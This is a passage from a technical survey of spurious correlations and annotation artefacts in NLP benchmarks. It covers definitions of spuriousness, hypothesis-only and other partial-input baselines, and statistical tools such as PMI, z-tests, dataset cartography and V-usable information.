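They also show how demanding the strict definition is. Suppose reviewers negate only one phrase in ten, so $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are both 0.9. "Delicious" is then 90% positive, although no writer has rejected anything and nobody is biased in any ordinary sense. Every feature is uninformative only if $\alpha = 0$ and both $\beta$ values are exactly one half. A larger grammar would have to meet more such conditions, and Eisenstein expects real data to meet them all only very rarely.

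He would concentrate on correlations like the one between pizza and praise, where a feature is informative but the label is invariant to it. These are the most likely to fail to hold in new data, because how often people mention something varies between sources more readily than what words mean. A different group of reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they are much less likely to use "amazing" as an insult.

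In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to the word "boring", which may be a stronger sign of a bad review for a book than for a kitchen appliance. Although the strength of this correlation varies, they don't count it as spurious, because the word bears directly on the reviewer's verdict.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn invariance into a requirement on models. Let $Z$ be something that shouldn't affect the answer, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would read if $Z$ had the value $z$ and everything else were the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

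$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

A model that predicts star ratings from film reviews might change its prediction when someone replaces the name of the comedian Adam Sandler in a review with that of the romantic lead Hugh Grant. If film genre is supposed to be irrelevant to the rating, the prediction should not have changed.

A link between genre and rating can come from a common cause or from how researchers selected the data. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many. Horror will then look like a well-liked genre. But Veitch and colleagues stress that whether using genre is illegitimate depends on what the model is for, so an analyst has to decide. Eisenstein likewise concludes that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task.

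Many researchers would like a model to attach sentiment to "delicious" and treat "wasn't" as a word that only reverses it. Invariance does not separate the two words, as Eisenstein acknowledges, and neither does informativeness. This gap is awkward because the habit of writing contradictions with "not" did much to start this line of research.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with "not" by asking two questions about a feature. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an item would lose its label if someone replaced the feature with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an item with a different label would gain the label if someone added the feature:

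$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\, Y = y\big)$$

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\, Y \neq y\big)$$

$Y(\cdot)$ stands for the label after the change, and both probabilities average over the rest of the text.

In one of their examples, the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary here. It isn't sufficient, because adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis won't reliably produce a contradiction. The film title "Titanic" is normally neither necessary nor sufficient for the opinion in a review. Swapping it for another title leaves the opinion the same, except in unusual cases such as a remark that some other film was "on a similar level as Titanic".

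Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity by having a language model fill in replacement words in 20 randomly chosen examples, then labelling the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap (a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words, which tends to go with entailment) and 0 for an exclamation-mark clue they had added to the data. The first two figures are rough because there were so few examples, but both are clearly higher than the third.

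They define a feature's spuriousness as $1 - \text{PS}$. They concede that this may be too strict, because context can modify the effect of almost any feature, which makes almost every feature at least partly spurious. That is close to Gardner and colleagues' conclusion, but it leads to different advice about what a good model should do. The model should ignore "Titanic" but use "not" together with the rest of the sentence.

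*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) seems to contradict this, because it treats both negation and word overlap as logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team edits the text. Joshi and colleagues replace a word such as "not" and let the meaning change. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model remove the word while keeping the relation between the sentences, for example by expressing the same contradiction without "not". So "not" can be essential to a particular sentence although contradictions in general don't need it.

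Ravuru and Srivastava also applied their method to two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. They found words that strongly predicted a review's label, and had enough examples to test five of them on SST-2 and eight on IMDB. Removing these words while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's predictions by less than one percentage point on average. They counted none of the 13 as exploited shortcuts. They argue that sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures.

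This is weaker support for "amazing" than it looks, because it doesn't show that BERT would understand "not amazing". An edit that preserves the sentiment will often replace one word of praise with another, so a model that only counted words of praise would pass.

### Correlations as useful defaults

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue against trying to remove every such correlation. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, and listeners fill the gaps with sensible assumptions. In 2022, the best answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, but in a conversation about 2019 it was Donald Trump, and in one about the first season of *The West Wing* it was Josiah Bartlet. A reader who made no assumptions couldn't answer the question when it was asked without context.

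Common sense also relies on defaults. People are usually happy to receive a gift, but not one they didn't want. If a dataset's makers added examples of unhappy recipients until gifts no longer predicted happiness, a model trained on it would lose a useful expectation. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they do want to discourage as defaults because stereotypes cause harm. They also doubt that balancing can succeed, because balancing single words leaves clues in pairs of words, and balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn.

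There is a good defence of the strict definition, and Gardner and colleagues give part of it. They agree that a system for sorting real film reviews should exploit "amazing", and call the word a red herring only when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. A defender could add that defaults are for cases where the context is missing. A benchmark item usually supplies the context, so a good test should check whether the model lets "not" or a sarcastic tone override the default.

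The two sides also disagree less about test sets than about training sets. Schwartz and Stanovsky mainly oppose balancing training data, while Gardner and colleagues want balanced data for testing and only "presumably" for training. A model could learn its defaults from ordinary text and still be tested on balanced data.

Such a test, however, contains far more negation and sarcasm than ordinary reviews do, so its score doesn't estimate how often the model would be right about ordinary reviews. A benchmark's makers have to choose whether to measure that accuracy or how well the model handles negation and sarcasm.

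### The three words side by side

| A correlation is spurious if… | "cat" in NLI | "not" in NLI | "amazing" in film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word alone predicts the label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| it predicts the label, but changing it wouldn't change the label | Often no | Usually no | No, at least in short reviews |
| the word isn't enough to produce the label | Yes | Yes, though the word is often necessary | Mostly yes |
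| there is no genuine reason for it | Yes | Debatable | No |
| it fails on new data | Yes, if the new photos show more cats | Probably, in text written for other purposes | Rarely, outside sarcasm and the like |

The word "cat" can change an item's correct label, even though its correlation with contradiction looks like a textbook artefact. If the premise describes a dog running through a field, "A cat is running through a field" is a contradiction, and changing "cat" to "dog" makes it an entailment. The suspicious part is the correlation across the dataset, which probably comes from the many photos of dogs. Calling that correlation spurious therefore requires looking at how the items were produced as well as what the word does in each of them. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about "not", which does affect meaning but whose correlation with the label also comes partly from writers'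 habits.

The probability of necessity works poorly for "amazing". Replacing the word in a one-line review may well change the label, but a long review usually contains other praise, so replacing one word would rarely change it. The measured necessity of "amazing" would then be low, which would put it in the same group as "Titanic" even though "amazing" clearly expresses an opinion.

### What a benchmark builder should do

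Under the strict definition, a builder should check how strongly each word predicts each label and change the items until the links disappear. This is practical when a program writes the items. *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese inference dataset about time, applied Gardner and colleagues' test during data generation and adjusted the vocabulary and sentence templates in response. Afterwards, most words had no detectable link to a label.

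Spurious correlations are harder to avoid when people write the items. Gardner and colleagues suggest prompting writers with pictures instead of text, or giving them random words to include, so that they are less likely to copy a pattern. When people edit existing items, the edits should change the label about half the time.

Reweighting an existing dataset to weaken some correlations can strengthen others. Serrano and colleagues reweighted the SNLI training items to make 3,866 words less predictive of the labels. The average gap between each word's label shares and an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but the corresponding gap for a random sample of 200 two-word phrases rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

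A benchmark builder can write pairs of items that differ only in details that should not affect the answer, such as actors' names, and check that a model answers both the same way. Feder and colleagues call these invariance tests and distinguish them from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the answer. Sensitivity tests suit words such as "amazing" and "not", which a model should not ignore.

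If a feature is necessary but not sufficient, Joshi and colleagues' analysis suggests keeping it fixed and varying the rest of the item, so that a word such as "not" appears with every label. But the new wording may be hard for other reasons. They tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but isn't entailed by the premise. It got 93.6% right on such pairs from MultiNLI but only 56.2% on those from HANS, a challenge set built to expose the overlap shortcut. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "probably", so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than the shortcut.

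Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend putting effort into large test sets and into training examples rich in negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models learn when a default doesn't apply. They also recommend letting models decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. The model could only choose between positive and negative, and it chose positive with 99.99% confidence.

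## Testing a model on only part of the input

Counting how often each word appears with each label misses clues that involve several words. A partial-input test can detect many of these at once. Researchers hide the part of each item that the task depends on and train a classifier on the rest. If the classifier still gets many answers right, the visible part must contain information about the answers.

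Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, divide the procedure into four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep, such as the hypothesis in NLI.
2. Remove everything else from both the training items and the test items.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training items.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test items.

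Researchers usually compare the model's score with the score from always giving the most common label, which can be surprisingly high. In ADD-1, a small inference dataset about adjectives, one label covers 85.3% of the test items, so a classifier that saw only the hypotheses and scored 85.3% might have learned nothing from them.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model trained on whole items has never seen one without a premise, so its answers to hypotheses alone may only reflect how it handles unfamiliar input. Testing such a model is still easier than training a new one on hypotheses alone. Some newer benchmarks have no training items, so researchers can train a classifier on most of the test items and score it on the rest. This is the idea behind the Test-set Stress-Test.

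### Hypotheses without premises

Gururangan and colleagues got their 67% on SNLI with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. On MultiNLI, fastText scored 53.9% on the "matched" test set, which has the same kinds of text as the training items, and 52.3% on the "mismatched" set, which has other kinds. The clues were almost as useful in unfamiliar kinds of text, which fits the view that they come more from the workers' habits than from the premises' sources.

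A stronger classifier can score higher using the same hypotheses, so the score from any one classifier is a minimum estimate of how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone. Feng and colleagues got 70.1% on SNLI this way with BERT.

Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets, using an older neural network called InferSent. On six of them, it did clearly better than always guessing the most common label.

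| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses or labels | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote a sentence for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | People wrote a sentence for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
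| FN+ | A program swapped single words | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | People labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | People labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | People labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On SPR, the classifier beat the best published result (80.6%) without reading the premises. Many of SPR's hypotheses have the form "X was sentient", and anyone can guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. These guesses rely on ordinary knowledge about experts and campaigns, not a quirk of the dataset's construction. Poliak and colleagues think the use of such knowledge belongs in a different category from artefacts, though it still means that those items don't test inference from a premise. A partial-input score combines both effects, and separating them requires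 looking at the items.

### Easy and Hard items

Gururangan and colleagues also used fastText to sort the test items. They called an item Easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone and Hard if it hadn't. Then they trained three of the best inference models of the time on the full training data, premises included, and scored them on each group.

DIIN, the most accurate of the three models, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on Easy items and 72.7% on Hard ones. On MultiNLI's matched set, it scored 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1% respectively. The gap between Easy and Hard was wider for the other two models. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts and that the field had overestimated their ability.

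The second conclusion is easier to accept than the first. A model that used only the clues that fastText found would get every Easy item right and every Hard item wrong, but DIIN got most of the Hard items right, so it must have used the premises or clues that fastText missed.

The Hard items may also be harder for other reasons. In 6.8% of the SNLI pairs that several people labelled, the majority label, which is the official one, differs from the writer's. The wording of such pairs suits the writer's label, so fastText would tend to get them wrong. If all such pairs ended up in the Hard group, they would make up about a fifth of it.

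Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built a stricter version of the split in *HypoNLI*. They collected short phrases that go with one SNLI label more than 80% of the time, and counted an item as hard only if every such phrase in it pointed to a wrong label. In one hard item, the premise describes a bare-chested man squeezing through a toilet seat ring, and the hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The word "no" suggests contradiction and "his way" suggests neutral, but the official label is entailment, which a careful reader could dispute because a bare-chested man can have chest hair.

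The Hard group can contain artefacts of its own. Gururangan and colleagues note that if someone deletes all the contradictions containing "no", the word will appear mostly in neutral and entailed items and become a clue to those labels. A model trained only on the remaining items could learn to treat "no" as a sign that an item is not a contradiction. So a good score on Hard items doesn't prove that a model can do inference.

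Newer models soon narrowed the gap. Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 91.7% on SNLI overall and 82.7% on the original Hard items. On their stricter hard set, however, it scored only 75.8%, compared with 98.9% on the matching easy set. All these model scores are now outdated, since they come from fine-tuned models of 2020 or earlier. The finding that most SNLI labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone is about the dataset, so newer models don't make it outdated in the same way.

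### Reading without the passage, or without the question

A model should need both the passage and the question to answer a reading comprehension item. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) removed each in turn. For the passage-only test, they paired each passage with a question from elsewhere but kept the original answer. For the question-only test, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them.

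| Dataset | Both parts | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What (missing names in news stories) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The neural networks differed between datasets, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In the Children's Book Test, the "question" is a sentence with a word missing and the passage is the 20 sentences before it. Adding those sentences slightly lowered the score on prepositions. This result needn't involve an artefact, since a reader can often supply a missing preposition from the sentence alone, but those items are still a poor test of reading a story.

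Models given only part of the input have scored well on bAbI, a set of 20 toy tasks that a program generates from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words. When the questions were shuffled among the passages, a model scored above 80% on four of the tasks. On another task, it scored 91% from the question alone and 93% with both the passage and the question.

Who-did-What keeps people's real names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models remembered facts about particular people. The CNN dataset prevents this by replacing names with numbered markers. Knowledge can matter even in tests written for human students. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) found in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* that models did much better than chance without the passage, which they attribute to world knowledge.

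### Claims without evidence

In fact verification, researchers can hide the evidence and show the model only the claim. The best-known dataset, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and other annotators then labelled each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that BERT labelled 61.7% of claims correctly without seeing any evidence. Always giving one label would score 33.3%, and a leading system that used evidence scored only about 8 points higher than BERT. The phrases that best predicted the label "refuted" were mostly negations such as "did not", "yet to" and "failed to". Of the training claims containing "did not", 83% were labelled "refuted", probably because adding a negation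 is a quick way to make a true sentence false.

World knowledge could be another reason, since some claims are obviously false to anyone who knows the subject. Schuster and colleagues tested this with two versions of InferSent. One started with word representations learned from a large body of text, which carry some world knowledge, and the other started with random ones. The first scored 57.3% and the second 54.1%, so most of the advantage over guessing didn't depend on that knowledge. We can't tell from this test how much BERT relied on world knowledge, because BERT had trained on Wikipedia itself.

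*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that adding an evidence sentence raised RoBERTa's score on FEVER from 61.5% with the claim alone to 88.9%. On two other datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the model did better with the claim alone, but the accompanying sentence in those datasets isn't evidence for or against the claim.

Newer fact-checking datasets also leak their labels, some more than others. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the claims from four such datasets. They report macro-F1, which averages each label's F1 score with equal weight so that a common label doesn't dominate.

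| Dataset | Claims | Claim only | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClimateCheck | Social media posts about climate | 59.5 | 32.8 |
| ClimateFEVER | Real-world claims about climate | 36.8 | 21.8 |
| AVeriTeC | Real-world claims on many topics | 37.1 | 23.3 |
| SciFact | Scientific claims written by experts | 39.6 | 33.2 |

On ClimateCheck, the word-counting classifier easily beat the top two systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition, which look up evidence and scored 31.5 and 28.7. The comparison favoured the classifier, because it had trained on ClimateCheck and the two systems had been developed for other data. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the systems' low scores mostly to bad evidence. A Llama model released in 2024 scored 44.8 when they prompted it with the claim alone and 32.0 when they added the evidence their search had found.

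Usmanova and colleagues had not trained Llama on ClimateCheck, so it had little chance to learn that dataset's particular clues. Its score of 44.8 was better than guessing, probably because its earlier training had included some climate science. The trained classifier scored 15 points higher, and that difference is more likely to come from patterns in the dataset.

### What a low score leaves open

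Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank datasets they tested, because a model needed both the question and the passage. Yet for over half of the CNN items that Chen and colleagues had read, a model only had to find one sentence in the passage that matched the question. Since this matching requires both the question and the passage, no partial-input test would show how easy the task is.

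SICK's hypothesis-only score is misleading too. Given only the hypotheses, InferSent did no better than always answering "neutral", but Lai and Hockenmaier had already caught most of the contradictions by looking for negative words in either sentence. The negation may often have been in the premise, which InferSent didn't see, and InferSent had only about half of SICK's 10,000 pairs to learn from.

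Feng and colleagues constructed an extreme case to show what a partial-input test can miss. Each premise contains one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis contains B, D or F. The pair of code words determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
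| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once. If the dataset consists of only these nine combinations, a classifier that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis can do no better than guess. A classifier that sees both can memorise the table and label every combination correctly without understanding English. The dataset would also satisfy Gardner and colleagues' strict definition, since no single word predicts any label.

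They then looked for something similar in SNLI by giving BERT the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the noun "camera" changed BERT's answer from entailment to contradiction, probably because people in photo captions often smile at the camera.

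Feng and colleagues consider the extra noun useless to a person, so they count the gain as an artefact. This seems too strong. In another of their examples, the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys" and the extra noun is "train". A person who knew that the premise mentioned a train would have some reason to guess entailment.

Claim verification has similar shortcuts. *When Verification Fails* (2026) examines three benchmarks in which a claim can contain several conditions. A model can pick the most prominent condition, check whether the evidence supports it and ignore the others. On the false claims in these benchmarks, this gives the same answers as checking every condition. A claim-only test could not detect this, because the shortcut uses the evidence.

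### What a high score says about other models

The hypothesis-only classifier is a different model from the full-input model whose score people care about. Its success shows that a full-input model could get many answers without the premise, but it doesn't show that the model does so. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person who learns from examples that make cheating possible, and who might cheat when the context is missing but still do the task properly when it is there.

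Researchers tested RoBERTa on SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had got right, after rewriting the premises so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking an ox in a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

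| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa usually gave the new label, so it clearly used the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when a neutral item became an entailment. Each figure comes from only 50 items. Still, the model did well when a contradiction became an entailment, so the clues that mark neutral hypotheses may have lowered its accuracy on the items that were originally neutral. RoBERTa had scored 91% on the ordinary test set, which also suggests that the artefacts had some influence.

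Elazar and colleagues automated a similar check by replacing each premise with one from another item chosen at random, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right answer. Across ten datasets, they found that how much a model ignored part of its input depended mainly on the dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger's claim that models don't ignore part of their input is therefore too broad.

Two models can get the same score using different methods. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied benchmarks that give a model the log of an AI agent's failed run and ask which step caused the failure. Answering properly usually requires comparing steps. On the AFTraj benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a word-counting classifier that read each step in isolation each found the faulty step in 82 of 163 runs, but they both succeeded on only 36 of the same runs. The classifier did better on errors planted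 by the benchmark's makers (65.7% against 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 did better on errors agents had made on their own (54.5% against 20.0%).

Labels can create clues in this kind of benchmark. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in τ-bench, replaying the run confirms a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the label follows a convention. In benchmarks where decisive steps are rare, the label nearly always marks where the agent gave up, so a rule that picks the last step is seldom wrong.

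Xu and Gao found an even stronger clue in 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game. The benchmark's makers planted an error in each run and then let the agent continue, but the steps after the error contain no written reasoning. The last step with written reasoning is therefore the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step only 58.8% of the time, so it evidently wasn't consistently choosing the last step with reasoning.

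To check which models depended on the clue, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the empty steps and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, and neither switched any of its correct answers to the new last step. Xu and Gao had also fine-tuned two small Qwen models on the benchmark's labels. These had scored almost 100% on the original runs, 41 points more than GPT-4.1, but after the change the larger one lost 31 to 36 points and the smaller one lost at least 97.

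## Finding the features that give the answer away

A classifier can label 67% of SNLI correctly without seeing the premises, so the hypotheses must contain clues to the labels. But the score doesn't show which words are the clues or which items are affected, and a dataset's makers need to know both before they can repair it.

### Pointwise mutual information

Gururangan and colleagues found SNLI's telling words by computing the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

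$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were independent. A PMI of 0 means there is no link between them. With base-2 logarithms, a PMI of 1 means they occur together twice as often as expected.

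PMI handles rare words badly. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a word that appears only once, in a contradiction, has a PMI of $\log_2 3$, or 1.585, with that label. "Nobody", which appears almost only in contradictions, has a PMI of 1.577. A ranking by PMI would put every one-off word in a contradiction, including typos, above one of the strongest clues in the dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI ("add-100 smoothing"), so that a single appearance hardly matters. But the choice of 100 is arbitrary, and it hides real clues that appear only a few dozen times.

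### The z-test

Gardner and colleagues replaced the arbitrary constant with a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that a word has no link to the label, so that the label's true share among items with the word is $p_0$ (one half with two balanced labels, one third with three). If the observed share is $\hat{p}$ in $n$ items, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

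The denominator is the standard deviation that $\hat{p}$ would have by chance, so $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the observed share exceeds the expected one.

In the film-review example, the writer's habits made 55.6% of the items with "amazing" positive. With 100 such items, $z$ is $0.056/0.05$, or about 1.1. With 1,000, the denominator falls to 0.0158 and $z$ rises to about 3.5. Chance alone would produce a value that high in only about one test in 5,000.

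That would be convincing for one word, but SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and a few would reach a $z$ of 3.5 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate (1%) by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to about 5, which "amazing" would need about 2,000 items to pass.

The table compares the measures on "nobody" and three invented words in a dataset with three balanced labels. The smoothed column adds 100 to a word's count with each label.

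| Word | Items | Share with its commonest label | PMI | Smoothed PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typing error | 1 | 100% | 1.585 | 0.010 | 1.4 |
| A rare but perfect clue | 50 | 100% | 1.585 | 0.363 | 10.0 |
| "Nobody" | 2,381 | 99.5% | 1.577 | 1.466 | 68.4 |
| A very common word | 10,000 | 36% | 0.111 | 0.108 | 5.7 |

As the last row shows, the z-test identifies a common word with a slight preference for one label as a statistically clear artefact, although PMI ranks it near the bottom. Gardner and colleagues found many such words in SNLI. "For" and "to" had the highest $z$ for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment. The result for "to" fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to make a sentence neutral.

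Gardner and colleagues then checked whether these words influence a trained model. They fed single words to a copy of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, already fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the average probability the model gave that label on the 50 words with the highest $z$ and on the 50 with the lowest. The average was higher for the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. So the model had learned the associations, but one-word inputs are very unnatural, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the same words may affect it differently inside a sentence.

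The test can also flag legitimate clues. Gardner and colleagues applied it to the grammar task of deciding whether a phrase belongs to a verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". A phrase starting with "of" after "have" almost always belongs to the noun, because English grammar hardly allows anything else. They don't count this as an artefact, so someone still has to review what the test flags. The test also checks only the features on its list, so a list of single words would miss the paired code words in Feng and colleagues' constructed dataset.

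### Dataset cartography

Another approach is to score items instead of words, so that researchers don't have to list possible clues in advance. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) does this by tracking how a model's answer to each training item changes during training. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the method records the probability $p_e$ that the model gives to the item's official label. Over $E$ epochs, the item's confidence is the mean of these probabilities and its variability is their standard deviation:

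$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat{\mu}_i\big)^2}$$

Over five epochs, a model might assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99 to the correct label of the SNLI contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The item's confidence (the mean) is then 0.97 and its variability (the standard deviation) is 0.03, which makes it "easy to learn". If the probabilities were 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, the confidence would be 0.56 and the variability 0.26, and the item would be "ambiguous". An item whose probability stays low throughout is "hard to learn".

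If artefacts make items easy, the ambiguous region should contain fewer artefacts. Gardner and colleagues tested this by balancing the labels in SNLI's ambiguous items and then running their z-test. Far fewer words had a detectable link to a label than in a random sample of the same size, so the difference wasn't just due to having less data.

But the map doesn't show why an item is easy. A model could learn the bamboo-seller item quickly because "not" predicts the label, or because the two sentences are simple to compare. Similarly, some hard-to-learn items require difficult reasoning, while others have the wrong label.

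### Usable information

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) measures difficulty in bits. A text can contain information that a model can't use. An encrypted film review, for example, still contains the reviewer's opinion, which anyone with the key can recover, but a model such as BERT can't find it. The V stands for a family of models, such as every version of BERT that fine-tuning could produce.

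To measure how much information about the labels a family can use, they fine-tune the same model twice. One copy, $g'$, sees the input as usual. The other, $g$, sees an empty text and can learn only how common each label is. The usable information in one item is

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

where $y$ is the official label and PVI stands for pointwise V-information. The average over held-out items from the same source estimates the dataset's V-usable information. In SNLI, $g$ gives each label a probability of about one third, so an item can score at most about 1.585 bits, when $g'$ is certain of the right answer. A negative score means that seeing the input made the model less inclined to choose the official label.

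One of the lowest-scoring items in SNLI's test set has the premise "An Asian woman dressed in a colorful outfit laughing" and the hypothesis "The woman is not laughing". The official label is entailment, which is plainly wrong. The item's PVI is −7.9, which means that BERT gave that label a probability of only about 0.14%. A low score can therefore indicate a labelling error. Items with features that give the answer away tend to have high scores, but so do items without such features that are easy for the model.

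Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for clues by changing the input and retraining the model. The table gives the average PVI, in bits, of SNLI items with each label.

| What BERT saw | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| The same words in random order | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Only the words that both sentences share | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 |
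| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

The hypothesis alone provides about half as much usable information as the whole item, for every label. More surprisingly, shuffling the words (second row) removes less than a tenth of the information BERT can use, so few SNLI items can depend on details such as who did what to whom. The shared words help most with entailment, but this isn't necessarily an artefact, because a sentence that follows from another naturally tends to reuse its words.

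Because training a new model for every word in the vocabulary would be impractical, Ethayarajh and colleagues test single words with the model they have already trained. They delete the word from each item with a given label that contains it and measure how much the label's probability falls. On SNLI, this found many of the same words as PMI had. But deletion can miss a clue when the item contains another clue to the same label. If a hypothesis contains both "nobody" and "sleeping", removing either may change the probability little because the other still points to contradiction.

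They also examined a hate-speech dataset of social media posts. Its text contains 0.724 bits of information that BERT can use, and keeping only 50 potentially offensive words leaves 0.490 bits. How much of this is spurious is debatable, since slurs are part of hate speech. But a model could do well on this dataset while missing hatred expressed without slurs.

*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts the measure to prompted models, so it doesn't always require fine-tuning. *Data Checklist* (2024) turns comparisons like those in the table into routine tests of a dataset. In every version, somebody still has to decide which part of the input to isolate.

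### Simple features in newer benchmarks

Most of the evidence so far comes from SNLI and other datasets of its time. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for similar clues in 19 benchmarks for large language models. The benchmarks cover legal, moral, causal and spatial reasoning, among other subjects, and each offers the same set of answers for every item, such as "true" and "false".

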